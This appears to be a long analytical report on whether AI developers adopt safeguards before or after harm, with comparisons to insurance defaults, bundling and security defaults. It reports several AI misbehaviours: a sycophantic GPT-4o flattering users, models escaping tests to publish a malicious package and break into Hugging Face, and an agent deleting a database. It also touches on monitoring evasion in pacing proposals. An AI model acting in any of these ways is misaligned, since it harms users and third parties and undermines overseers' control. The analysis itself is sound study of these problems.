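Replit, Railway, Character.AI and OpenAI all added protections after a harm. But like the disasters that led to laws, these cases were chosen because they fit the pattern, so they are poor evidence for it. The Stanford AI Index recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, according to CSIS. Suppose every company involved had a 20% chance of adding some protection in the next three months, whether or not anything had gone wrong. About 72 incidents would then be followed by a new protection by coincidence, and an account that left out the other 290 would make it look as if harm had prompted the protections.

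The details of a case can make up for some of this. There is good evidence that the PocketOS incident caused Railway's change, because the change closed the exact gap the agent had used and Railway attributed it to the incident. The evidence for Replit is nearly as good, because the new safeguard addressed the kind of accident that had happened and arrived within days. The lawsuit probably affected the timing of OpenAI's parental controls, but the company had at least begun work on them by then.

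ChatGPT for Teens is much harder to attribute to any one event. By August 2026, state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and several states had passed laws on chatbots. That month, Meta settled a major case over teenagers' use of social media, and a New Mexico court ordered the company to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including some that involve AI chatbots. OpenAI had also said in September 2025 that it was building the age-estimation software that the new product relies on.

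A comparison between companies would be more persuasive than any of these stories. Researchers could record when each of the main chatbots added alerts for parents, then check whether companies facing lawsuits added them sooner than similar companies that were not being sued. They would have to include companies that added protections without a public incident, even though journalists have little reason to write about those companies.

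A lawsuit against one company can also affect another that has not yet been sued. When eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) observed in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations echoed those Meta had just settled. Those lawsuits came too late to explain ChatGPT for Teens. But OpenAI had been able to watch the case against Meta for years, and may have added protections because it expected similar legal costs, even if its view of the danger to teenagers had not changed.

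## Which safeguards AI developers adopted before harm, and which after

Replit and Railway added safeguards after accidents, but a fair test of the lag also has to include safeguards that developers adopted early. The table compares six safeguards at OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The six safeguards were chosen to include both early and late adoption, so the table can't show which is more common.

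| Safeguard | What people knew beforehand | What prompted it | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, from September 2023 | AI might help people make weapons | Forecasts and political pressure | Yes, but OpenAI and Anthropic loosened parts |
| OpenAI's tests for flattery, May 2025 | OpenAI's own rules warned against it | Complaints about a ChatGPT update | Still in use in August 2025 |
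| xAI's limits on image editing, January 2026 | "Undressing" apps dated from about 2019 | Sexualized images of real people | Unclear |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Attackers had already misused a weaker Claude model | Mythos's skill at finding software flaws | Both Anthropic and OpenAI still released some models this way in September |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer 2026 | A model might escape during a test | Break-ins by its models during tests | It lasted several weeks |
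| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | The summer's break-ins | A higher safety standard, by its own account | Planned to end in January 2027 |

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model fueled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively, and acknowledges that this behavior could raise mental health concerns. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

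OpenAI's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). Some expert testers had also told the company before it launched the update that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy, its other test results looked good, and people who tried the update liked it.

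The Decoder (2025) reported that one cause was that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' "thumbs up" ratings. These ratings rewarded flattery because people often enjoy it. The trial with users had the same weakness because it also measured what people liked, so more trials of that kind would have given OpenAI more confidence in a bad update.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after the launch, without waiting for proof that anyone had been injured. It could act quickly because it still had the previous version. It then pledged to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch and to improve its pre-release tests, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The programmer Simon Willison had criticized the company's first statement as thin, but he welcomed the second and compared it to a good engineering report on an outage (Willison, 2025).

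OpenAI was still using the new test in August 2025, when its safety report on GPT-5 included a sycophancy score. GPT-4o scored worse than GPT-5, but OpenAI brought it back that same month for users who missed its warmth.

### Grok's edited photographs

xAI had much more warning. Governments had been trying to limit software that "undresses" women in photographs since about 2019, when the first such app appeared, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Grok, xAI's chatbot, could edit photographs on Musk's social network X, and xAI had given it a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content. By early January 2026, researchers had found it producing thousands of nonconsensual sexualized images an hour, Nolan (2026) reported.

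On 9 January, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. This made abusers easier to identify but let anyone who paid continue. Five days later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the restriction applied to paying subscribers too. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the block was not yet fully working.

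By then, California's attorney general had opened an investigation, and several countries had blocked Grok or begun inquiries. The images were no more harmful on 14 January than on 9 January, but xAI was under more legal and commercial pressure. According to DW, X said it would stop users generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. The ban on editing photographs applied everywhere, so fear of prosecution can't explain all of the change. Still, the case fits the second explanation better than the first, since it is hard to believe that xAI had never thought of this use.

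### Frameworks that set limits in advance

Safety frameworks are the best evidence that developers anticipate harm. They list dangerous abilities before any model has them and describe what the developer will do if a model gains one. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of helping people with only basic technical knowledge to make and use biological or chemical weapons. A developer can test for this by having novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without. If 10% succeed without the model and 30% with it, the model has tripled the success rate, and the developer may have to add safeguards before releasing it.

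Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The companies were responding to forecasts of harm rather than to an attack that had used AI. Politics probably affected the timing, because Britain asked leading developers for their safety policies before it hosted an international AI summit in November 2023. The frameworks have also changed products. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against its use in developing weapons because the company could not rule out that the model was capable enough to need them.

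Developers give up little by promising to stop at a dangerous ability while their models are far from having it. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their promises as models got closer. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead.

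Some revisions added safeguards. Anthropic's new version added regular public reports on risk, and Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to cover harmful manipulation. But the promises that OpenAI and Anthropic loosened were the ones that could make them fall behind a rival, as one would expect from the race between developers described earlier.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

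In April 2026, two months after weakening its promise, Anthropic still held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, so that they could fix flaws in important programs before attackers had a similar tool. Two research groups, METR and Epoch AI, had tested the model before its release, according to online notes titled *Epoch AI*. The title of another analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, describes how far the model had advanced. After a jump that large, Anthropic could learn little about the new model's danger from accidents involving earlier models.

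In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. Anthropic restricted Mythos after this smaller harm involving a weaker model, but before any known attack with Mythos itself, which is the kind of learning McGregor hoped for.

Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access to Mythos, though it is hard to say how many. The restriction also brought publicity, and Anthropic may not have had enough computing capacity to serve everyone anyway. The practice continued with other models. In September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models first to selected partners.

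### The break-ins of summer 2026

Limiting who can buy a model does not prevent accidents during the developer's own tests. Anthropic had deliberately run its models without their normal cyber safeguards in the tests that led to the break-ins disclosed in July. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), a later model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

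Developers can't say that nobody had thought of this, since Trout had warned of such an accident in 2025.

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the rogue agent hacks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that it was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

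In June, before the break-ins became public, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was ready to pause training on its own. Anthropic had written that it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause. OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After their own accidents, both companies paused some training without waiting for a government. These pauses were expensive, which suggests that harm can lead to more than cheap protections like OpenAI's parental controls.

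The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is harder to classify. It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that its main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well it acts as people intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay of that length would halve a three-month lead.

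Even if no new incident caused the delay, Anthropic raised its standards only four months after the July disclosures. Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that public pressure had also grown. The company had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, so it could afford a delay more easily than a startup short of cash. The delay is best described as protection against a future catastrophe, adopted after a much smaller harm.

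### The dispute over OpenAI's culture

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its model launches. In early October 2026, after resigning, he wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". OpenAI relies on what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Robinson called this trial and error, and argued that it guarantees regular failures that grow as the systems become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

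A safety employee who quit OpenAI wanted the kind of safeguards used in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when needed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

Both accounts can be accurate, because the two sides disagree about when OpenAI needs to slow down. A pause after a break-in supports both the company's claim that it is willing to stop and Robinson's claim that it waits for something to fail. To answer him, OpenAI would have to show how often it has held back a model because of a test result, before any accident. Robinson's account is one employee's judgment, though he was unusually well placed to see what happened before each launch.

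OpenAI's repeated changes to its safety teams give some support to Robinson's view. In 2023, it promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the safety of superhuman AI, then disbanded the team the next year. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained as he left that safety had come second to "shiny products". The Next Web reported that OpenAI later merged safety into its research organization as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said the change would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. If that happens, it would answer part of Robinson's complaint, but safety staff may find it harder to stop a launch if they report to the people building the model.

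Gans's model of learning from use supports iterative deployment when a developer can notice a harm and reverse it. For example, OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o within days, and the experience gave it a test it had lacked. Robinson's objection applies to failures that the developer can't undo, such as a break-in at another company.

### Anthropic's proposal for pacing

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers could slow down before an accident by agreeing on limits to how capable their models could become, and not passing each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. He proposed basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and is generally lower for better models.

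Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he welcomed the idea and published the company's loss figures, but warned that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The last two columns apply two hypothetical limits to them.

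| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability score | Would a loss limit of 0.88 stop it? | Would a score limit of 140 stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | No | Yes |

The loss limit would stop GPT-4.5 and allow o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also objected that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He added that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

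Kaplan would therefore also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors working inside each company would check the figures. They would be needed because Anthropic's capability score relies mostly on private tests and outsiders can't reproduce it.

Kaplan's capability measures also have a weakness. A developer can forecast a model's loss before training it, but can measure its capability only afterward. A limit on capability might therefore stop a release without preventing a dangerous model from being stolen or escaping during tests. Using both measures would reduce this problem, and he does not suggest abandoning loss.

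Anthropic has adopted a related rule on its own, waiting 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. If it replaced its best internal model every 60 days, it would go without the new model's help for almost a quarter of that time, though it could keep using the old one. This rule and the pretraining delay are better evidence of what Anthropic will give up than the common limits, which are still only a proposal.

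### Foresight or low cost?

These cases may show that developers anticipate the harms they study and miss the ones that emerge in ordinary use. Frontier developers employ specialists in biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the frameworks and the Mythos restriction address those dangers. Sycophancy emerged from millions of everyday conversations, and OpenAI had a rule against it but no way to measure it.

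This interpretation does not fit Grok, because undressing apps had been notorious for years. The July break-ins are also a problem for it, because they happened in tests of a danger that both companies were studying. The companies' specialists had thought hard about what a model could do but too little about where it was running.

A more cynical interpretation is that developers act early only when they give up little by doing so. The frameworks fit this well, since OpenAI and Anthropic committed to them while the dangerous abilities were distant and loosened their promises later. Grok fits too, because xAI could have blocked these edits from the start but would have lost a feature that attracted users.

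Cost does not explain why OpenAI lacked a sycophancy test for GPT-4o, though. A test would have been cheap, and OpenAI could have used it to avoid an embarrassing withdrawal. Cost also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos or delayed its next model. Amodei argues that precautions can save or earn a developer as much as they cost. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. If he is right, some precautions cost a developer less than they seem to. However, Amodei runs Anthropic, which benefits from this account, and competition for recruits did not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from loosening their frameworks.

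Whether developers foresaw the harm better explains the GPT-4o case, while the burden of the safeguards better explains Grok and the weakened promises. The pretraining delay, which Amodei said would last at least six weeks, will provide another test in January 2027. If Anthropic's security or alignment work is unfinished by then and the company waits longer while its competitors keep training, it will be hard to argue that developers take early precautions only when the burden is small.

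## Defaults and bundling: protection without a separate decision

OpenAI's tests for sycophancy protect everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who have never heard of the problem. Making a protection the default, or bundling it with a product, can likewise cover people who would otherwise have to choose it themselves.

Defaults and bundling suit people who misjudge rare harms, because neither requires anyone to think about the risk. Someone who treats a 1% chance as zero will not look for a safeguard, but also has little reason to remove one that is already included. In the worked example, managers who put the chance of disaster at 0.5% value the $40,000 safeguard at $34,600, so they think they would be $5,400 better off without it. Suppose the maker of the AI agent includes the safeguard in its price and refunds $40,000 to any business that opts out. If opting out takes more than $5,400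 of staff time, these managers will keep the safeguard.

A default has less influence on a business that expects others to bear 70% of the loss. That business values the safeguard at $20,800, so it gains $19,200 by taking the refund and will put up with much more paperwork to get it. The agent's maker must also be willing to offer the safeguard. If most of the harm falls on other people, the maker may leave the safeguard out or ship it switched off, in which case customers who never change the setting go without it.

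### Car insurance and flu shots

Around 1990, New Jersey and Pennsylvania began letting drivers choose between a full right to sue after an accident and a cheaper policy that restricted lawsuits. New Jersey drivers got the cheaper policy unless they asked for the full right, while Pennsylvania drivers got the full right unless they gave it up. About 20% of New Jersey drivers ended up with the full right to sue, compared with about 75% in Pennsylvania. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) used the two states in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions* to illustrate how framing affects real insurance purchases.

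Pennsylvania drivers kept the full right even though it cost them more. Insurers there had to cut premiums by 22% for drivers who gave it up but by only 10% for the rest, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. Other differences between the states may explain part of the gap. But if drivers in both states wanted roughly the same thing, at least one default left many of them with a policy they would not have picked, so the value of a default depends on the judgment of whoever sets it.

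In 2010, the psychologist Gretchen Chapman and her colleagues ran a randomized test of defaults in vaccination. They told 239 university employees that they had an appointment for a flu shot, which they could change or cancel, and told another 239 that they could make an appointment. Of those given an appointment, 45% got the shot, compared with 33% of the others.

Some patients who get a flu shot at a default clinic appointment might have gotten one at a pharmacy anyway. Chapman, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Default clinic appointments promote influenza vaccination uptake without a displacement effect*, checked for this with 886 patients of a New Jersey medical practice. The practice vaccinated 27% of patients who received an appointment by default, 18% of those invited to make one and 17% of those who received no letter. Among the roughly 300 patients who reported whether they had a flu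 shot anywhere, 74% of those with a default appointment had one, compared with 65% of those with an invitation. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers allowed for age and previous vaccination. They found no sign that the appointments merely moved shots from one place to another.

A drawback of the default was that 71% of the patients who left their automatic appointments in place didn't turn up, which is about four missed appointments for every extra person vaccinated. A default appointment saves people the trouble of booking, but they still have to go to the clinic. Insurance can avoid this problem because a homeowner given flood cover by default is covered without doing anything more.

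### Default flood cover

In *Default options and insurance demand*, Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021) asked 1,187 homeowners in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to imagine buying a house with a 1 in 1,250 yearly chance of flooding. Half saw a home insurance policy without flood cover and could add it, while the other half saw a policy with flood cover and could remove it. The cover cost €64 a year in the Netherlands and £56 in the United Kingdom, equal to the expected loss.

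Including flood cover by default raised the share of Dutch homeowners who chose it by 17 to 18 percentage points. It made no overall difference in Britain, where more people have been flooded and nearly all homeowners already have the cover. But it did affect Britons who reported neither a flood nor a flood policy, and those who were most risk-averse. The default therefore worked best on people who had probably never thought about whether to get flood cover. Dutch homeowners who had the cover by default also expected to feel more regret if they went without it and were less likely to call it too expensive. These differences statistically accounted for about a third of the effect.

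These choices were hypothetical. *Encouraging Resiliency With Auto-Enrollment in Supplemental Flood Insurance Coverage* (Conell-Price, 2021) describes a study in which Conell-Price, Kunreuther and Kousky examined real purchases. A private American insurer sold an add-on for $35 a year that paid up to $10,000 toward rebuilding with flood-resistant materials. For some months, it automatically included the add-on in applications from certain regions, while customers elsewhere had to ask for it. The researchers estimated that automatic inclusion raised take-up from 12% to 35%.

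The insurer did not assign customers at random, but earlier sales figures show that take-up was similar in both regions when every customer had to ask for the coverage. A more important limit is that everyone in the study was already buying flood insurance. The result shows that a default can increase protection among people already seeking it, which is easier than reaching people who aren't. Even with the default, about two-thirds of customers removed the $35 item from their bill.

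### The dispute over the size of default effects

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share who took it by about 27 percentage points on average. The results varied widely, with 46 sets showing a clear positive effect, ten showing no clear effect and two showing the default backfired.

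An average like this is too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign of missing failures, though they warned that their test was unreliable when results vary so much. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, were much more pessimistic about nudges, the broader category of small changes to how a choice is presented. They reanalyzed a large collection of published studies and estimated how many failures were missing. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the average effect fell from 0.58 standard deviations to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. They called the evidence for that group undecided.

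In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) avoided missing unpublished failures by obtaining the records of every trial run by two American government nudge units. Nudges in academic journals had raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the governments' 126 trials. This comparison contains hardly any evidence about defaults, although it is often used against them. The governments' trials mostly tested letters, emails and reminders, and DellaVigna and Linos excluded the only trial that changed a default. They also observed that defaults tend to have larger effects than other nudges.

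*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026), a reanalysis, challenges the near-zero average effect that Maier and colleagues found for nudges as a whole. Maier and colleagues' method assumes that true effects are spread evenly on either side of the average. Because published studies contain few negative results, the method implies that many unpublished nudges backfired, and these cancel out the successes. If most nudges do a little good and a few do a lot, there need not be any such failures. Even under Maier and colleagues' assumptions, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations.

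The effect of a typical default is above zero but probably below 27 points. Neither number is much use for predicting the effect in a particular AI setting, because results depend heavily on what the default is for. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for environmental choices. Digital security offers closer comparisons, because companies there have switched on protections for millions of people at once.

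### Two-step login

Two-step login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get into an account. Google began offering it for free in 2011, and the danger of stolen passwords was well known. Yet in January 2018, fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it, according to CyberScoop's *Less than 10 percent of Google users turn on two-factor authentication*.

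Google could have raised that figure by making the extra step compulsory, but it held back. At a conference, Google engineer Grzegorz Milka asked how many people the company would drive away by requiring it (Washington Times, 2018). His question shows why the provider's incentive matters even when a protection addresses a risk that people misjudge. A user who leaves costs Google money right away, while much of the harm from a stolen account falls on its owner.

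In 2021 Google began switching two-step login on automatically. Kim (2022), then Google's director of account security, reported in *Making you safer with 2SV* that the change had covered more than 150 million people and that break-ins to their accounts had fallen by half. That figure comes from comparing the same users before and after the change, without a control group. Google also started with the users least likely to get locked out, those whose accounts already had a backup such as a phone number. Even so, automatic enrollment seems to have reached far more people than ten years of voluntary sign-up.

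Business customers have mostly accepted similar defaults. Microsoft says on a marketing page that it turned on basic security settings for 20 million customers with free accounts and that 94% kept them. In *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (2022), Microsoft justified extending the settings to existing customers by noting that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked a second login step.

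That last figure means little without knowing how many accounts overall lacked the second step. If 10% of all accounts had it, those accounts were at least 100 times less likely to be hacked than the rest; if only 1% had it, they were about ten times less likely. Either ratio would be impressive, but people who turn on extra security may also be more careful in other ways.

### Instagram's teen accounts

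Instagram has tried both optional and default protections for teenagers. Its parental supervision tools, introduced in 2022, work only if a parent and a teenager both agree to use them. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned them on by the end of 2022, and that fewer than 10% of the parents involved had changed any of their child's settings.

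In September 2024 Instagram's owner, Meta, began moving teenagers into Teen Accounts, which are private by default and limit who can message them and what content they see. Meta said the following April that at least 54 million teenagers had such accounts and that 97% of those aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions. Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, so the 97% partly reflects how few parents gave it. The figure excludes users aged 16 and 17, who can loosen the settings on their own.

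We would also expect a high retention rate if the restrictions did very little. In September 2025, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* with academic researchers and several child-safety groups. They tested 47 of Instagram's safety features using mock teen and adult accounts.

| Result | Number of features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective or no longer available | 30 | 64% |
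| Reduced harm, but with limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Worked as described | 8 | 17% |

For example, testers could get around some search blocks with small changes in spelling. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools and that teenagers in the new accounts saw less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact. Béjar and the groups campaign for stricter regulation of Meta, and they counted every feature equally, though some matter much more than others. Meta faces lawsuits over the same subject as its figures. An independent comparison of harm among similar teenagers with and without the restrictions would be better evidence than the report or Meta's figures.

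A protection's overall effect is its take-up multiplied by its effectiveness. If parental supervision halves a teenager's exposure to harm and 10% of families use it, it prevents 5% of the harm overall. A default that 97% of teenagers keep does no better if it prevents only 5% of the harm to each of them, and it may lead parents to think the problem is solved. ChatGPT for Teens, which also protects users by default, should be evaluated the same way.

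### Keeping protection after the fear fades

Defaults can also help people keep protection they have already bought. Homeowners buy flood insurance after a flood and then let it lapse, so Gallagher suggested automatic renewal or multi-year contracts. A flood would still prompt them to buy insurance, but they would stay covered after they stopped thinking about the risk.

Many flood insurance policies lapse within a few years. Of the federal flood policies that Americans took out in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, 49% after two and 20% after eight, according to research by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Howard Kunreuther. Some of those homeowners had moved, and others had paid off the mortgage that required the policy. But people also cancel because they haven't had a loss. In a ten-period experiment by Kunreuther and colleagues, a few participants dropped their insurance after several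 periods without a loss, presumably because they felt they had wasted their premiums.

Most New York recipients of disaster aid after Hurricane Sandy dropped their insurance once they no longer had to keep it. Automatic renewal might have helped, because they would have stayed insured unless they chose to cancel. The change would have cost the government very little.

A fixed-price contract lasting several years is harder to offer because the insurer has to set the price before it knows how the risk will change, and it will charge extra for that uncertainty. Automatic renewal lets the price change, so a company can overcharge customers who don't pay attention. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that 6 million loyal home and car insurance customers overpaid by about £1.2 billion in total in 2018. From 2022 it banned insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new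 ones.

For AI, protections are probably more likely to lapse when a business changes products. A company frightened by news of a deleted database may restrict what its agent can do, then replace the agent six months later and use the new one's default settings. Carrying the old restrictions over would solve this if someone checks that they still make sense, since a rule written for the old agent may block harmless work or fail to cover a new ability.

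### Catastrophe cover in ordinary home insurance

British home insurance has included flood cover since the 1960s. About 95% of homeowners have it, but only 39% of Robinson and colleagues' British participants said they did. Bundling had probably protected many of the rest without their knowing it.

Other countries differ in whether insurers have to include natural catastrophes in ordinary property insurance:

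| Country | How homeowners get the cover | Approximate share with it | Price | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | The law adds it to all property insurance | Nearly all on the mainland | A surcharge of 20% of the premium, up from 12% before 2025 | Backs a state reinsurer without limit |
| New Zealand | Comes with any home policy that covers fire | More than 90% | A levy of up to NZ$480 a year plus tax, as set in 2022 | Runs the scheme and guarantees its payments |
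| Germany | Optional extra | Slightly more than half | Depends on the risk to the building | Often pays aid after major floods |
| Italy, for homes | Optional extra | Less than 10% | Depends on the risk to the building | Usually pays for much of the rebuilding after earthquakes |

The schemes differ in what and whom they cover. New Zealand's was designed for earthquakes and covers flood damage only to land, so private insurers cover flood damage to houses. In 2025, Italy began requiring businesses, but not households, to insure against natural catastrophes.

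In France, the surcharge on an average home policy rose from roughly €25 to €40 a year in 2025. Few people would cancel their home insurance over that amount. Everyone pays the same rate, so a family on a hill subsidizes a family beside a river, which keeps the price low for people in danger. This helps take-up but removes one reason not to build beside the river. German insurers charge by risk, so their prices reflect the danger more accurately, but cover is expensive for those who most need it.

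Bundling alone may not explain the gap between the four countries, because they also differ in their hazards and in how they give disaster aid. A comparison within Germany is better evidence. Homeowners in the state of Baden-Württemberg had to insure their buildings against natural hazards until 1994. Three decades later, about 94% still had the cover, compared with just over half in the country as a whole. Insurers had kept the cover in existing policies when the requirement ended, and most owners never removed it.

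Take-up is low in the rest of Germany, and public money has paid for some of the damage. After floods killed more than 180 people in July 2021, the federal and state governments set up a reconstruction fund of up to €30 billion. Homeowners who expect such help have less reason to buy insurance. The coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to include natural hazard cover in all new home insurance policies, add it to existing ones, and consider letting owners opt out.

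Bundling may work mainly because it removes the choice. When people can choose between a bundle and a separate policy, the bundle does not necessarily attract more buyers. Robinson and Botzen found in *Can we nudge insurance demand by bundling natural disaster risks* that Dutch and British homeowners showed more demand for separate disaster insurance than for a policy that combined it with other risks. Earlier experiments, mostly with students, had given mixed results. An insurer that merely advertises a combined policy should therefore not expect French levels of take-up.

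French insurers largely excluded floods and earthquakes before the law of 1982, because one disaster can produce thousands of claims at once. The state made bundled cover possible by requiring it and promising to pay if losses became too large. AI insurers face the same difficulty when many customers rely on one model. A government guarantee could lower their prices, but taxpayers would then bear the cost of a widespread failure, and developers might take less care to prevent one.

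### Security conditions in cyber insurance

Insurers can also bundle a protection with coverage by requiring customers to have it. Cyber insurance, which covers costs from hacking and data breaches, is the closest precedent for AI. Insurers sold it for years without asking much about customers' security. Between 2019 and 2021, ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, multiplied. Insurers paid out far more than they expected, so they raised prices and demanded better security. The broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices were 130% higher at the end of 2021 than a year earlier.

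Many insurers began turning away businesses unless they used two-step login for remote access, kept backups out of an attacker's reach and monitored their computers for intruders. This gave managers who had never worried about ransomware a reason to act. But the insurers, whose business is estimating risk, also acted late. Security experts had recommended all of these measures before the claims arrived. The insurers may have needed the losses to learn which measures mattered enough to require, or competition may have stopped each of them from asking more of customers than its rivals did.

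Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity, argued in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurers have done little to reduce the risk they cover, and that AI insurers are unlikely to do much better. One obstacle is that insurers often pay a claim without learning how the attack succeeded or which safeguard would have prevented it. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, they found that lawyers commonly direct the investigation after a breach and discourage written reports, which an opponent could use in court.

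Insurers also have difficulty checking customers' answers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, which had stated in its application that it used two-step login, a condition of the policy. After a ransomware attack, Travelers said it discovered that the company used two-step login only for its firewall, not its servers. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, which left the company uninsured.

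The conditions may still have had some effect, even if Schwarcz and Wolff are right. Two-step login stops many attacks, and some businesses adopted it because an insurer insisted. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare businesses whose insurers tightened their conditions with similar businesses whose insurers did not. Comparing insured with uninsured businesses would be misleading, since insurers turn away those with the worst security. The conditions may also loosen when insurers compete harder for customers, as insurers have done since cyber insurance prices started falling in 2023.

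### An undo period for AI agents

Railway's 48-hour delay before deletions become permanent is a good candidate for a default on every service that hosts data for AI agents. It would protect customers who never imagined that an agent could delete their database. As with bundled flood cover, they wouldn't have to do anything further, whereas people given a pre-booked flu appointment still have to attend it.

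The delay requires little extra storage. A business that deletes 1% of its data each day would need about 2% more storage to keep two days of deletions. Asking a person to approve every action is a much larger burden. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 15 seconds to read, a programmer spends 50 minutes a day approving them. Programmers are likely to turn off a default that takes that long and leave on one they hardly notice. Some will still object to the undo period, for example because they want to remove a customer's private data at once. The host should therefore let a person, but not the agent, delete something immediately.

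Some customers might move to a competitor that doesn't impose the delay. Suppose a host has 10,000 business customers, each with a 1% yearly chance that an agent causes a $2 million loss, and an undo period would prevent 80% of those losses. If customers have to turn it on and 10% do, they suffer about 92 losses a year. Now suppose it is on by default, and 85% keep it, 10% turn it off and 5% leave for a host without one. The same 10,000 businesses, including those that left, then suffer about 32 losses a year. The default prevents about 60 more losses a year than the opt-in setting, worth about $120 million.

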